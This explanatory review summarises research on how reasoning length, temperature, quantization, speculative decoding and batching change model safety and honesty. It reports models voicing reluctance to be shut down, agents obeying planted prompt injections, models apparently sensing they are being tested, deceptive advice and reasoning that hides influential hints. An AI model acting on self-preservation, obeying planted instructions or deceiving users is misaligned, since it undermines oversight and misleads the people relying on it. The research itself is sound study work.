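Gema and colleagues tested safety with 15 existing sets of questions about behavior that might matter in advanced AI, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. They focused on a set about survival because the trend there was clear. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at 71% to 72% for DeepSeek R1. On questions about accepting correction, several models did worse once reasoning was switched on, but further reasoning made little difference. Most of the remaining results were flat or noisy. Focusing on a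 clear trend is a reasonable way to find a problem, but it gives a poor estimate of how common the problem is.

### What a question about being turned off can show

In one of the survival questions, the user tells the model that a better assistant exists and that the model will be unplugged. The model must then choose whether it is okay with that. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to dismiss the subject with lines like "I don't have a sense of self-preservation". With a large reasoning budget, it often described something like reluctance and questioned whether the feeling was real or simulated. In one example, it picked "not okay" because that option seemed to convey its mixed reaction better. The two-option format counts this kind of hesitation as unwillingness.

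The percentages are also hard to interpret by themselves. Picking at random would give 50%, so a fall from 60% to 47% could mean that the model became more inclined to choose staying on, or that its answers became less consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for the second possibility. It reproduces an example in which Sonnet 4 gives a different answer to a question about being disconnected in nearly every sample.

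Nobody in these tests was switching anything off, and the model had no way to resist. Its responses are evidence of what it tells people, but only weak evidence of what it would do with access to its own server. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives another reason for caution. When interviewed about its circumstances, Opus 5 most often raised the concern that its self-reports might be unreliable, although that concern is itself a self-report.

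The result still matters for testing because a developer's figure for how a model talks about shutdown depends on how long the model reasoned. For Sonnet 4, the figure differed by 13 points depending on reasoning length.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

A model that gives the unsafe answer half the time might do so on the same half of the questions in every run, or it might be tossing a coin on each one. The average is the same, but the first pattern looks like a stable preference and the second like noise. Hägele and colleagues, in research from Anthropic's fellows program, separate the two by splitting a model's error into bias, which is the consistent part, and variance, which is the part that changes from one sample to the next:

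$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Under squared error, the first model has an incoherence of 0. The coin-tossing model has a total error of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its incoherence is 0.5.

The researchers sampled at least 30 answers per question from Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, coding tasks and some of the same AI-risk questions. In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions, meaning that models that failed after long reasoning were less likely to fail the same way twice.

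Hard questions take longer, so the link between longer reasoning and incoherence could simply reflect difficulty. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared samples of the same question that had more reasoning than usual with those that had less. The longer samples were clearly more incoherent, although about equally accurate. But when they raised the reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

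These results are compatible. A run that goes wrong early may be long because the model keeps doubling back, so the trouble causes the length. Raising the budget, by contrast, gives every run more room to reason, including room to catch mistakes. The link between long reasoning and erratic errors is therefore a reason to be suspicious of an answer that took the model unusually long at a given setting, but not a reason to lower the model's effort.

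Combining parallel attempts is a more dependable way to reduce scattered errors. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 attempts, and variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias didn't change. For refusals, a majority vote would reinforce whichever response the model already favors. With five independent attempts, a model that refuses a harmful request 90% of the time would refuse it about 99% of the time, but one that refuses 40% of the time would drop to about 32%. The method is also little use once an agent has taken an action it can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

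### Agents and hidden instructions

Web pages and documents that an agent reads during a task may contain instructions planted by someone else, a risk that chat models mostly don't face. An agent that reasons about what it has read might notice that the instructions didn't come from its user. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports how often planted instructions succeeded in coding tasks, with reasoning on and off and without the company's additional safeguards.

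| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.29% |

Switching reasoning off more than doubled the risk for Opus 4.8 but made almost no difference for the two newer models. About 45 of 8,000 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded in one condition, and about 33 of 8,000 in the other. Those attempts covered only 40 scenarios, so the difference may well be due to chance. The newer models seem to have learned to ignore planted instructions whether or not they reason first.

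For direct requests, the same document combines results with reasoning on and off. Opus 5 refused an average of 93.75% of malicious tasks that involved operating a computer, which could mean the same rate in both conditions or 100% in one and 87.5% in the other. Anthropic also combines the conditions in its main API results for harmful requests (96.34% harmless responses) and over-refusal (0.09%), although the over-refusal rate is so low that reasoning could have made little difference to it.

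More reasoning could also make the tests less trustworthy by giving a model more opportunity to work out that it is being tested. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an evaluation group, found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high effort. Without a matching figure for low effort, it is unclear whether effort is the cause, but good behavior at high effort still warrants further scrutiny.

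### Why the results differ

Results for GPT-oss-20b support both sides of the argument. When the model had to infer goals from a long text, higher reasoning effort raised its share of safe responses from 7% to 76%. On the prompts that Ri and colleagues used, turning reasoning on left at least 70% of its verdicts unchanged. Since the model is the same, the difference most likely comes from the task. The comparison is not exact, because one experiment changed the effort level and the other switched reasoning off entirely. The classifier results suggest that a model usually recognizes an openly harmful request as it reads the prompt. When it has to infer the goal, there may be nothing to recognize until it has done some reasoning.

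The effect of reasoning also depends on the model. Ri and colleagues tested four models, and reasoning pushed only GPT-OSS-20B toward refusal. The effort results of Fu and colleagues come from that model and its larger version. Qwen and Phi may not gain as much from higher effort, because reasoning moved them away from refusal on ordinary prompts. Some of the gain in the GPT-oss models may also be general caution, which would count as safety in a test made up only of harmful goals.

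The rest of the disagreement arises mostly because the experiments measured different behaviors: a model's stated feelings about being unplugged, its refusal of a request, and its obedience to a planted instruction. There is no strong reason to expect one setting to change them all in the same direction.

If this account is right, low reasoning effort affects safety most when a model has to work out from long material what it is helping with, and least when the request is short and explicit, as in much of standard safety testing.

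## Do the settings change how honest a model is?

A model can mislead its user by stating something false, answering when it should admit that it doesn't know, sounding more certain than it should, or lying, which means saying something that it doesn't itself represent as true. Any of these can harm a user who relies on the answer, but experiments on settings have measured false statements far more often than lies.

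### Temperature and false statements

Developer guides often recommend a low temperature for factual work. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024) observed that these guides rarely cite evidence and that people choose temperatures largely by guesswork.

A low temperature makes a model's answers consistent but not necessarily true. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% to three possible answers, and the second is correct. Greedy decoding picks the 40% answer every time and is always wrong, while sampling at temperature 1 gives the correct answer 35% of the time. A user who checks the greedy answer by asking again gets the same mistake and may take the repetition as confirmation.

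Greedy decoding should still do slightly better on average. If a model's probabilities are accurate, so that answers it rates at 40% are correct 40% of the time, then greedy decoding is right as often as its top answer. Sampling at temperature 1 is right with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

Over many questions like the one above, greedy decoding would be correct 40% of the time and sampling 34.5%. When the model puts 95% on one answer and 5% on another, the rates are 95% and 90.5%. Greedy decoding's advantage is modest and depends on the model's probabilities being accurate.

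Measured effects are modest too. For the largest controlled test, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), Roig ran 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, eight times each. Roig, who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, generated documents from a database of known facts so that software could score the answers without a judge model. Some questions were about people or things not in the documents, and any specific answer to those counted as a fabrication.

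Temperature mattered much less than the choice of model or the length of the documents. With documents totaling 32,000 tokens, overall accuracy typically differed by about 2 percentage points between a model's best and worst temperatures, but by more than 70 points between the best and worst models. The lowest fabrication rate was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens, but at 200,000 tokens every model fabricated more than 10% of the time.

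Roig reports that a temperature above 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and concludes that setting the temperature to 0 can increase fabrication for most models. The count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it compares the best of three higher temperatures with temperature 0 alone. If the four temperatures differed only by chance, temperature 0 would give the lowest rate in about a quarter of the combinations, but it did so in 47%. It also gave the highest overall accuracy in 60%.

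The clearer disadvantage of temperature 0 is repetition. With long documents, some models repeated themselves until they reached the output limit, and did so up to 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at 1.0. Once a phrase has repeated a few times, repeating it again can become the most probable continuation, so greedy decoding keeps repeating it.

Earlier results were mixed. *HalluDial* (2024) found that the rate of false statements in dialogue stayed fairly stable at low temperatures and rose sharply at higher ones. *DAHL* (2024) tested four open models on biomedical text at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and found no consistent trend. Temperature therefore seems to have only a minor effect on factual accuracy within the normal range. A low setting is a reasonable default for short answers, but it can't be relied on to prevent false statements.

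### Reasoning and false statements

Turning reasoning on can change a model's factual accuracy a lot, but lengthening the reasoning usually changes it little. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models on questions they had to answer from memory. The table shows results for five of them on short factual questions, first with little or no reasoning and then with a small amount. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the correct and wrong answers.

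| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% |

With reasoning on, GPT-5 improved in every respect. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave far more wrong answers because it attempted many more questions. The share of its attempts that were wrong barely changed, from about 70% without reasoning to 68% with it. Qwen3-8B declined to answer much more often with reasoning on, but its knowledge didn't improve. The Sonnet 4 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the model's prompt also changed when reasoning was on.

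Surprisingly, reasoning helps even with questions that need no working out. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives two reasons: the extra tokens allow more computation whatever they contain, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, and far fewer of those it had never stored.

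A small amount of reasoning seems to provide most of this benefit. When Zhao and colleagues raised effort further, o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy barely changed. Wrong answers to the short factual questions rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b, but fell by 4.4 for Grok-3 mini.

These changes came mostly from shifts in how willing the models were to answer. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. Of the questions Grok-3 mini stopped getting wrong, it declined 93% and answered 7% correctly.

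In one example, gpt-oss-20b moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" while inventing supporting details. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also report that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. This is weaker support for confirmation bias, because the high-effort reasoning was over eight times as long, so the wrong answer appeared after more tokens than at low effort.

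They also give a mathematical reason why reasoning has limits. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers and the model's weights hold an amount of information I about the correct one. However long the model reasons, and however many attempts it makes,

$$\Pr(\text{not correct}) \geq 1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log m}$$

If a model learned nothing about someone's birthday in training, I is 0 and m is 365, so it must fail at least 88% of the time. This bound is loose, since guessing would fail 99.7% of the time. The formula counts declining to answer as a failure, so it gives an upper limit on accuracy but doesn't predict how often a model will say something false.

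More reasoning can make a model more accurate when it has access to evidence. With a search tool, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on hard research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, accuracy stayed the same and wrong answers rose by over 10 percentage points.

Parallel attempts reduced wrong answers more consistently, although accuracy barely improved for most models. Taking the most common of 15 answers lowered GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers by 8 points. In about three-quarters of the cases where voting removed a wrong answer to a short factual question, most attempts had declined to answer.

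A new model can also give both more correct answers and more false ones than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had 11% higher accuracy than Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of factual recall, but also a 6% higher rate of false answers. This result compares two models, so it isn't evidence about the effect of the effort setting.

### Admitting ignorance

Some questions can't be answered as asked. If a user asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, the model should ask for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with missing details, false premises or unknown answers. It measured how often models abstained, which includes asking for clarification or pointing out the problem.

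Their best-known result, that reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, concerns training rather than an inference-time setting. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that developers had trained them from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The two models in each pair have different weights, so a customer could not undo the effect by lowering the reasoning budget.

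Kirichenko and colleagues tested the reasoning budget separately by cutting off s1.1's reasoning after 512 to 4,096 tokens. On answerable math and science questions, accuracy rose with the budget. Abstention didn't improve on one set of unanswerable math problems and got worse on another. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend, but changing the effort level of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. A larger budget can therefore make abstention worse, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that reasoning training does.

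The models often detected the problem. Their reasoning expressed uncertainty more often than their final answers did, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models detect unsolvable problems without reporting them. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards definite answers. If so, extra reasoning gives a model more chances to invent the missing detail and reach a definite answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

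Most of these tests used a temperature of 0.8, so they cannot show what temperature does. The closest evidence comes from Roig's questions about things missing from the documents, because the right response is to say that those things are missing. Fabrication rose slightly with temperature in some models and fell in others.

### Overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the statements it gives with 80% confidence are true. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable ordinary ones, but that forcing them to reason for longer did not necessarily improve their calibration further. Even the reasoning models rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

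More reasoning can also raise a model's confidence in wrong answers. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every reasoning level. On these questions, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for a Claude model from low to high reasoning. Because the sample included only wrong answers, any rise in confidence increased calibration error, so the result doesn't show whether the models became worse calibrated overall.

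Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the reasoning budget more finely. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from the reports of the UN's climate panel and asked how confident the panel's experts were in each. The model overstated the experts' confidence by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. Its accuracy rose from 41.7% to a peak of 45.0% on a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The early gain was only ten statements, so it could be noise.

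This experiment measures whether a model overstates other people's certainty, which may differ from whether it overstates certainty about its own answers. Search raised accuracy to 88.3%, but the published reports show the confidence level beside each statement, so the model may sometimes have found the answer there.

Temperature matters most when testers judge a model's uncertainty by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. Under greedy decoding the answers nearly always agree, so their agreement doesn't show whether the model is sure. Raising the temperature produces alternative answers, but *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested values from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that higher ones did not consistently make false answers easier to detect. Some of the added variety was unrelated to error. No study appears to have varied temperature alone and measured the confidence a model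 states in words.

### Saying what the model does not believe

To detect a lie, a tester needs evidence of what the model believes. In the MASK test, the tester first asks the model for its belief, then applies pressure and checks whether the model contradicts it. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 lied slightly more often on this test than Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 5, and less often than the other models in the comparison. Because these results compare different models, they don't show whether the same model lies more at one effort level than another.

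The closest controlled evidence is about the advice models give. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something, such as a raise lost by admitting that a colleague did the work. When models had to choose immediately, they favored honesty about 80% of the time. They recommended it more often when they reasoned first, and in open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Reasoning also helped in Gemini 3 Flash, but setting the reasoning level to low, medium or high made a negligible difference.

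Part of the benefit may come from the request to reason rather than the reasoning itself, since in some cases the model's preferred answer changed before it had written any reasoning. The written reasoning was a poor predictor of deceptive advice. A judge model that saw the reasoning but not the decision recognized about 97% of the cases that ended in honest advice but only 53% of those that ended in deceptive advice.

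Yuan and colleagues argue that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. Part of their evidence is that deceptive answers changed more often when the researchers sampled again at temperature 1.0. Some of that difference arises because honest answers are more common. If a model chose honesty 80% of the time on every dilemma, a deceptive answer would flip in 80% of new samples and an honest one in 20%, even if deceptive answers were not inherently less stable. Measurements of internal activations support their explanation more clearly in a Gemma model than in a Qwen model.

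None of this directly measures lying, because a model that advises users to be honest may still deceive them. What models say about being shut down also changes with reasoning length, but it too may differ from what they would do.

A model can also mislead by leaving out the real reason for its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested whether models mention hints that influenced them. At higher effort, OpenAI's two open models followed hints about as often but mentioned them more, so they concealed fewer of the hints they followed. This may be only because longer reasoning gave the judge more text in which to find a mention. However, DeepSeek V4 Pro concealed hints less often than the larger OpenAI model, even with shorter reasoning.

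For temperature, there appears to be no study that changes it alone and measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs.

### Cognitive biases and the reasoning actually used

In people, slower thinking can correct some errors of quick judgment. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether the same is true of models. The experiment used 30 short management scenarios covering six biases, including anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it, and framing, where a choice depends on whether the options are presented as gains or losses. Seven models from four families answered each scenario with and without the biasing detail, ten times per condition at temperature 1.0, for a total of 12,350 calls.

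The bias score compares the average answers:

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_{\text{biased}} - \mu_{\text{neutral}}}{n - 1}$$

Here n is the number of options on the answer scale, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model's answer shifted in the same direction as people's answers do. A score of 0 means the irrelevant detail made no difference.

Reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts, and no model became reliably less biased as it reasoned more. Anchoring was the only bias that clearly went in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.163, or about one step on a seven-point scale. Framing went in the opposite direction, with a score of −0.336. Asking models to restate the numbers in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but by less than a tenth, and with only five scenarios, the reduction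 could be due to chance.

This is not a test of honesty, because a biased answer can be sincere. Its most useful finding for the other experiments is that the requested budget poorly predicted how much the models reasoned. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens at each requested budget.

| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
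| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within its reasoning limits but used less than a tenth of the tokens that the largest one allowed. OpenRouter, which relayed the requests, converts limits into effort levels for OpenAI's models, and GPT-5.1 reasoned equally briefly at all three. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept reasoning even when the limit was 0. Kraishan therefore analyzed how many tokens each model used instead of the limits. For the same reason, the finding of no improvement is also weak evidence about reasoning much beyond 3,400 tokens.

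Effort levels have the same problem. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that models used almost the same number of tokens on arithmetic at low and high effort. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 5 showed visible reasoning in none of 720 calls at low effort, none at medium and only 24 at high. Its choices barely changed between levels, which is unsurprising if it rarely reasoned at any of them. Finding no change between effort levels therefore means little unless the researchers report how many tokens the model used. Zhao and colleagues did report this, and o4-mini's reasoning grew more than eightfold, so its unchanged accuracy is evidence that further reasoning didn't help it recall facts.

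## What happens to safety when a model is served faster or more cheaply?

A company can make answers faster or cheaper by shortening the model's reasoning, storing its weights with fewer digits, using a smaller model to draft the text, or processing many users' requests together. All of these can change what the model writes, some much more than others.

### Shorter reasoning

Most models follow a requested token budget only loosely. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two models to follow it more closely. The models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, could already follow instructions such as "Think for 1,024 tokens". The team then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that were both safe and close to a randomly chosen target length. Operators of the resulting models can set the length of reasoning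 for each request.

The tests covered lengths from 512 to 3,600 tokens under greedy decoding and measured both skill and safety. Scores on science, logic and math questions rose with length, although the math gains levelled off at about 2,048 tokens. The share of safe responses to 60 harmful requests also rose. However, Llama Guard 3 supplied both the safety reward in training and the safety scores in the test, so the models may partly have learned to produce responses that it rates as safe.

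Balaji and colleagues also quantized the models. With 8-bit weights, safety scores fell by 3% to 7%, only a few responses out of 60. With 4-bit weights and 512 tokens of reasoning, the share of safe responses fell from 40% to 10%. The models' skill also dropped sharply at 4 bits, so an ordinary quality test would have revealed the problem.

The paper argues that a quantized model can make up for its losses by using the time it saves to reason for longer. Its figures for the smaller model don't quite support this. The 8-bit version reasoned for 2,048 tokens in 19.1 seconds, yet scored 1.4% lower on safety than the original did with 1,024 tokens in 14.9 seconds.

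### Stopping when the answer looks settled

A fixed limit gives easy questions more reasoning than they need and cuts hard ones short. Early-exit software tries to stop each run once the model has reasoned enough for the question. One common method pauses the reasoning at intervals, adds a phrase such as "Final Answer:" and records the model's answer. When several of these answers agree, the software ends the reasoning.

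Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 versions of this rule on competition math. They set three standards in advance. The strictest required the rule to save at least 10% of tokens and lower accuracy by no more than 1 percentage point. The loosest allowed a drop of 3.5 points but required a saving of at least 30%. No version met any of the standards.

A model will give an answer when forced to, even if it hasn't worked one out. In one example, a model gave 37 as its answer ten times in a row before it reached the correct answer, 46. Mo and colleagues also tested two differently worded prompts at the same points in the models' reasoning. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third.

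Stopping early also does more harm than good when the model would later have changed its answer. A rule that required twelve matching answers before stopping cut token use by 32%, but it stopped 216 runs at answers the model would later have changed. In 155 of those runs, stopping prevented a correction, and in only 16 did it preserve a right answer that the model would have replaced with a wrong one. A different method stops when the model assigns a high probability to its trial answer at a natural break in the reasoning. It cut token use by 28% and lowered accuracy by only 0.33 points.

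These experiments measured accuracy, not safety. Agreement may be a better signal for refusals of openly harmful requests, because Ri and colleagues found that models had nearly settled whether to refuse after a fifth of their reasoning. Stopping early is probably riskier when a request's harmful purpose only becomes apparent through reasoning, because the model could stop before the step that reveals it.

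### Setting a budget from an error rate

Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, let the operator choose an acceptable error rate and have the software find the stopping rule. The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator chooses a maximum error rate, ε.
2. The software runs the model on a validation set of questions with known answers and records its confidence as it reasons.
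3. For each possible confidence threshold, the software calculates how often stopping there would give a wrong answer, then adds a margin because the validation set is small.
4. Among the thresholds whose adjusted error rate is at most ε, it picks the one that wastes the least reasoning.

The margin provides a guarantee of the form

$$\Pr\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where λ̂ is the chosen threshold, R is its true error rate on new questions of the same kind, and δ is the accepted chance that the validation set was misleading. A second threshold stops the reasoning when confidence is rising too slowly, which saves tokens on questions that the model is unlikely to solve. It has its own error rate, for giving up on questions that the model could have answered.

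Wang and colleagues tested the method with 50 validation questions and 40 random splits of the data. The actual error rate often exceeded the target without the margin, but stayed below the target when the margin was used. The method controlled the error rate less well when the validation questions needed less reasoning than the test questions.

This study also measured only accuracy on math and science questions. A company could in principle count harmful answers instead of wrong ones, but it would need far more data because harmful answers are rarer. If n validation prompts produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 prompts with no harmful answers, and those prompts would have to resemble what users send.

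### Quantization

The hardware reads the model's weights from memory to generate each token, so storing each weight in fewer bits makes the model faster as well as reducing the memory it needs. Models commonly use 16 bits per weight, which allow 65,536 values. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software has to round each weight much more coarsely.

Standard quantization methods choose the rounding that best preserves the model's ordinary calculations. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* that this goal leaves out safety training. In their tests, quantized models could still predict text well after losing much of their safety behavior. Adding alignment to the goal preserved more of that behavior at 4 bits.

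*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurements, comparing 51 combinations of model and storage format across six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ are three popular families of quantization methods. The table shows the largest change in refusal rate for each format, according to a judge model. The last column counts the models whose refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points on a separate measure while their text quality fell by no more than 2 points.

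| Format | Models tested | Largest change in refusal rate (points) | Refusals fell but quality held |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GGUF, 6-bit | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| GGUF, 5-bit | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 16.4 | 1 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 | 4 |

The number of bits alone is a poor predictor of how often a model will refuse. The 4-bit GGUF versions refused about as often as the originals, while some 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions refused less than half as often. A company that checked only text quality could have approved seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions without noticing the drop in refusals. In Llama 3.2 1B, the quality score even rose by 8 points.

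On the separate measure, those seven versions lost between 12 and 68 points. That measure appears to rely on standard refusal phrases, so it may miss refusals that are worded unusually. Quantized models that lost refusals also tended to open their replies in more varied ways, so the measure could overstate the loss. The judge's figures are probably more reliable, and they still show very large losses.

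The losses were also much larger in the smallest models, at 62 and 68 points in the 1-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 21 and 23 points in the 3-billion version and 12 and 16 in Mistral 7B. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models behave more consistently after quantization. It describes the wider findings as mixed, with one study suggesting that moderate quantization can make a model harder to attack. The extreme losses are therefore a strong reason to test small quantized models directly, but they are a poor estimate of how much safety frontier models would lose.

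Quantization can also affect factual reliability. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measured how often models invented software package names when writing installation commands. The rate rose moderately with 8-bit quantization and sharply with 4-bit. This is also a security problem, because an attacker could publish malicious code under an invented name.

Whether a quantized model states what it internally represents as true may depend more on the prompt than on quantization. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) found that quantized models still represented true and false statements differently inside the network, even when a deceptive prompt led them to state something false. The correct information seems to have remained in the model even though its output was false.

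### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding saves time because the large model can check several tokens from the small draft model in one pass instead of generating them one by one.

Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026), in *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, set out the exact acceptance rule. If the large model gives a proposed token x probability p(x) and the draft model gives it d(x), the software accepts the token with probability

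$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{d(x)}\right)$$

When it rejects a token, it draws a replacement from the probabilities that the draft model set too low:

$$r(x) = \frac{\max(p(x)-d(x),\,0)}{\sum_v \max(p(v)-d(v),\,0)}$$

Suppose the large model would open a reply with "I can't" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, while the draft model's probabilities are 60% and 40%. The software always accepts a drafted "I can't", because the large model gives it a higher probability than the draft model does. It accepts a drafted "Sure" with probability 0.1/0.4, or 25%, so "Sure" opens 10% of replies. In another 30% of replies, the software rejects "Sure", and the replacement must be "I can't", the only token whose probability was too low in the draft model. The final probabilities are 90% and 10%, the same as the large model's.

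Approximate versions lose this guarantee because they accept more drafts or use a simpler replacement step. The table shows two of them applied to the same example.

| Rule | Replies that open with "Sure" |
|---|---|
| Large model alone | 10% |
| Exact speculative decoding | 10% |
| Replacement drawn from all the large model's probabilities | 13% |
| Every acceptance probability raised by 0.25 | 20% |

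According to Valluri and colleagues, the simpler replacement step is widely used. Its effect depends on the draft model. Here the draft model is more compliant than the large model, so the approximation makes the system more compliant. A more cautious draft model would make the system refuse more.

Kadadekar tested speculative decoding on three pairs of small models in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026). At temperature 0, the larger model puts all its probability on one token, so the exact rule rejects any other token. With this rule, 91% of 2,859 outputs were identical to what the larger model wrote alone. Kadadekar attributes the other 267 to rounding, and only 10 of them received a different safety label. Even a draft model trained to prefer harmful responses made no difference to any of 4,006 outputs.

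An approximate rule also made no significant difference in this experiment, but the comparison could have missed changes smaller than about 7 points. The result applies only to temperature 0. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that under deliberate attacks, six approximate methods preserved less of a model's safety than of its coding and math ability, mainly because of draft tokens accepted early in a response.

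Approximation can also save less time than it seems to. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) found that approximation makes outputs longer, which the usual measures of speed and acceptance don't show. Longer outputs are also more likely to hit a hard token cap.

Valluri and colleagues use speculative decoding to get some of the benefit of early stopping without its main risk. Their software drafts an answer from partial reasoning while the model keeps reasoning, then checks the draft against the completed reasoning and keeps only the part that passes. This cut total response time by up to 24.1%. If the checking is exact, a premature answer wastes some computation but doesn't become the final answer.

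### Variation at temperature 0

Batching can change outputs even at temperature 0, because it alters the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. Rounding also depends on the number format. Bf16 and fp16 are both common 16-bit formats, but bf16 covers a wider range and keeps fewer digits, so it starts rounding whole numbers above 256, while fp16 starts above 2,048. Real systems often use more digits for the running total, which reduces the errors but does not remove them.

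Most of the resulting changes in output don't affect safety. In the speculative decoding experiments, switching from fp16 to bf16 changed 36% to 53% of the output bytes, but no safety rate changed by more than 3 points, the margin within which Kadadekar had decided to treat two systems as equivalent.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested the effect of batching on three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. At temperature 0, varying the batch conditions changed 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of labels on ordinary ability tests. A manual review of 63 suspected changes found that only 17 were real. In many of the others, the model had refused in different words and the automatic scorer had misread the refusal. After this correction, the rate was about 0.16%.

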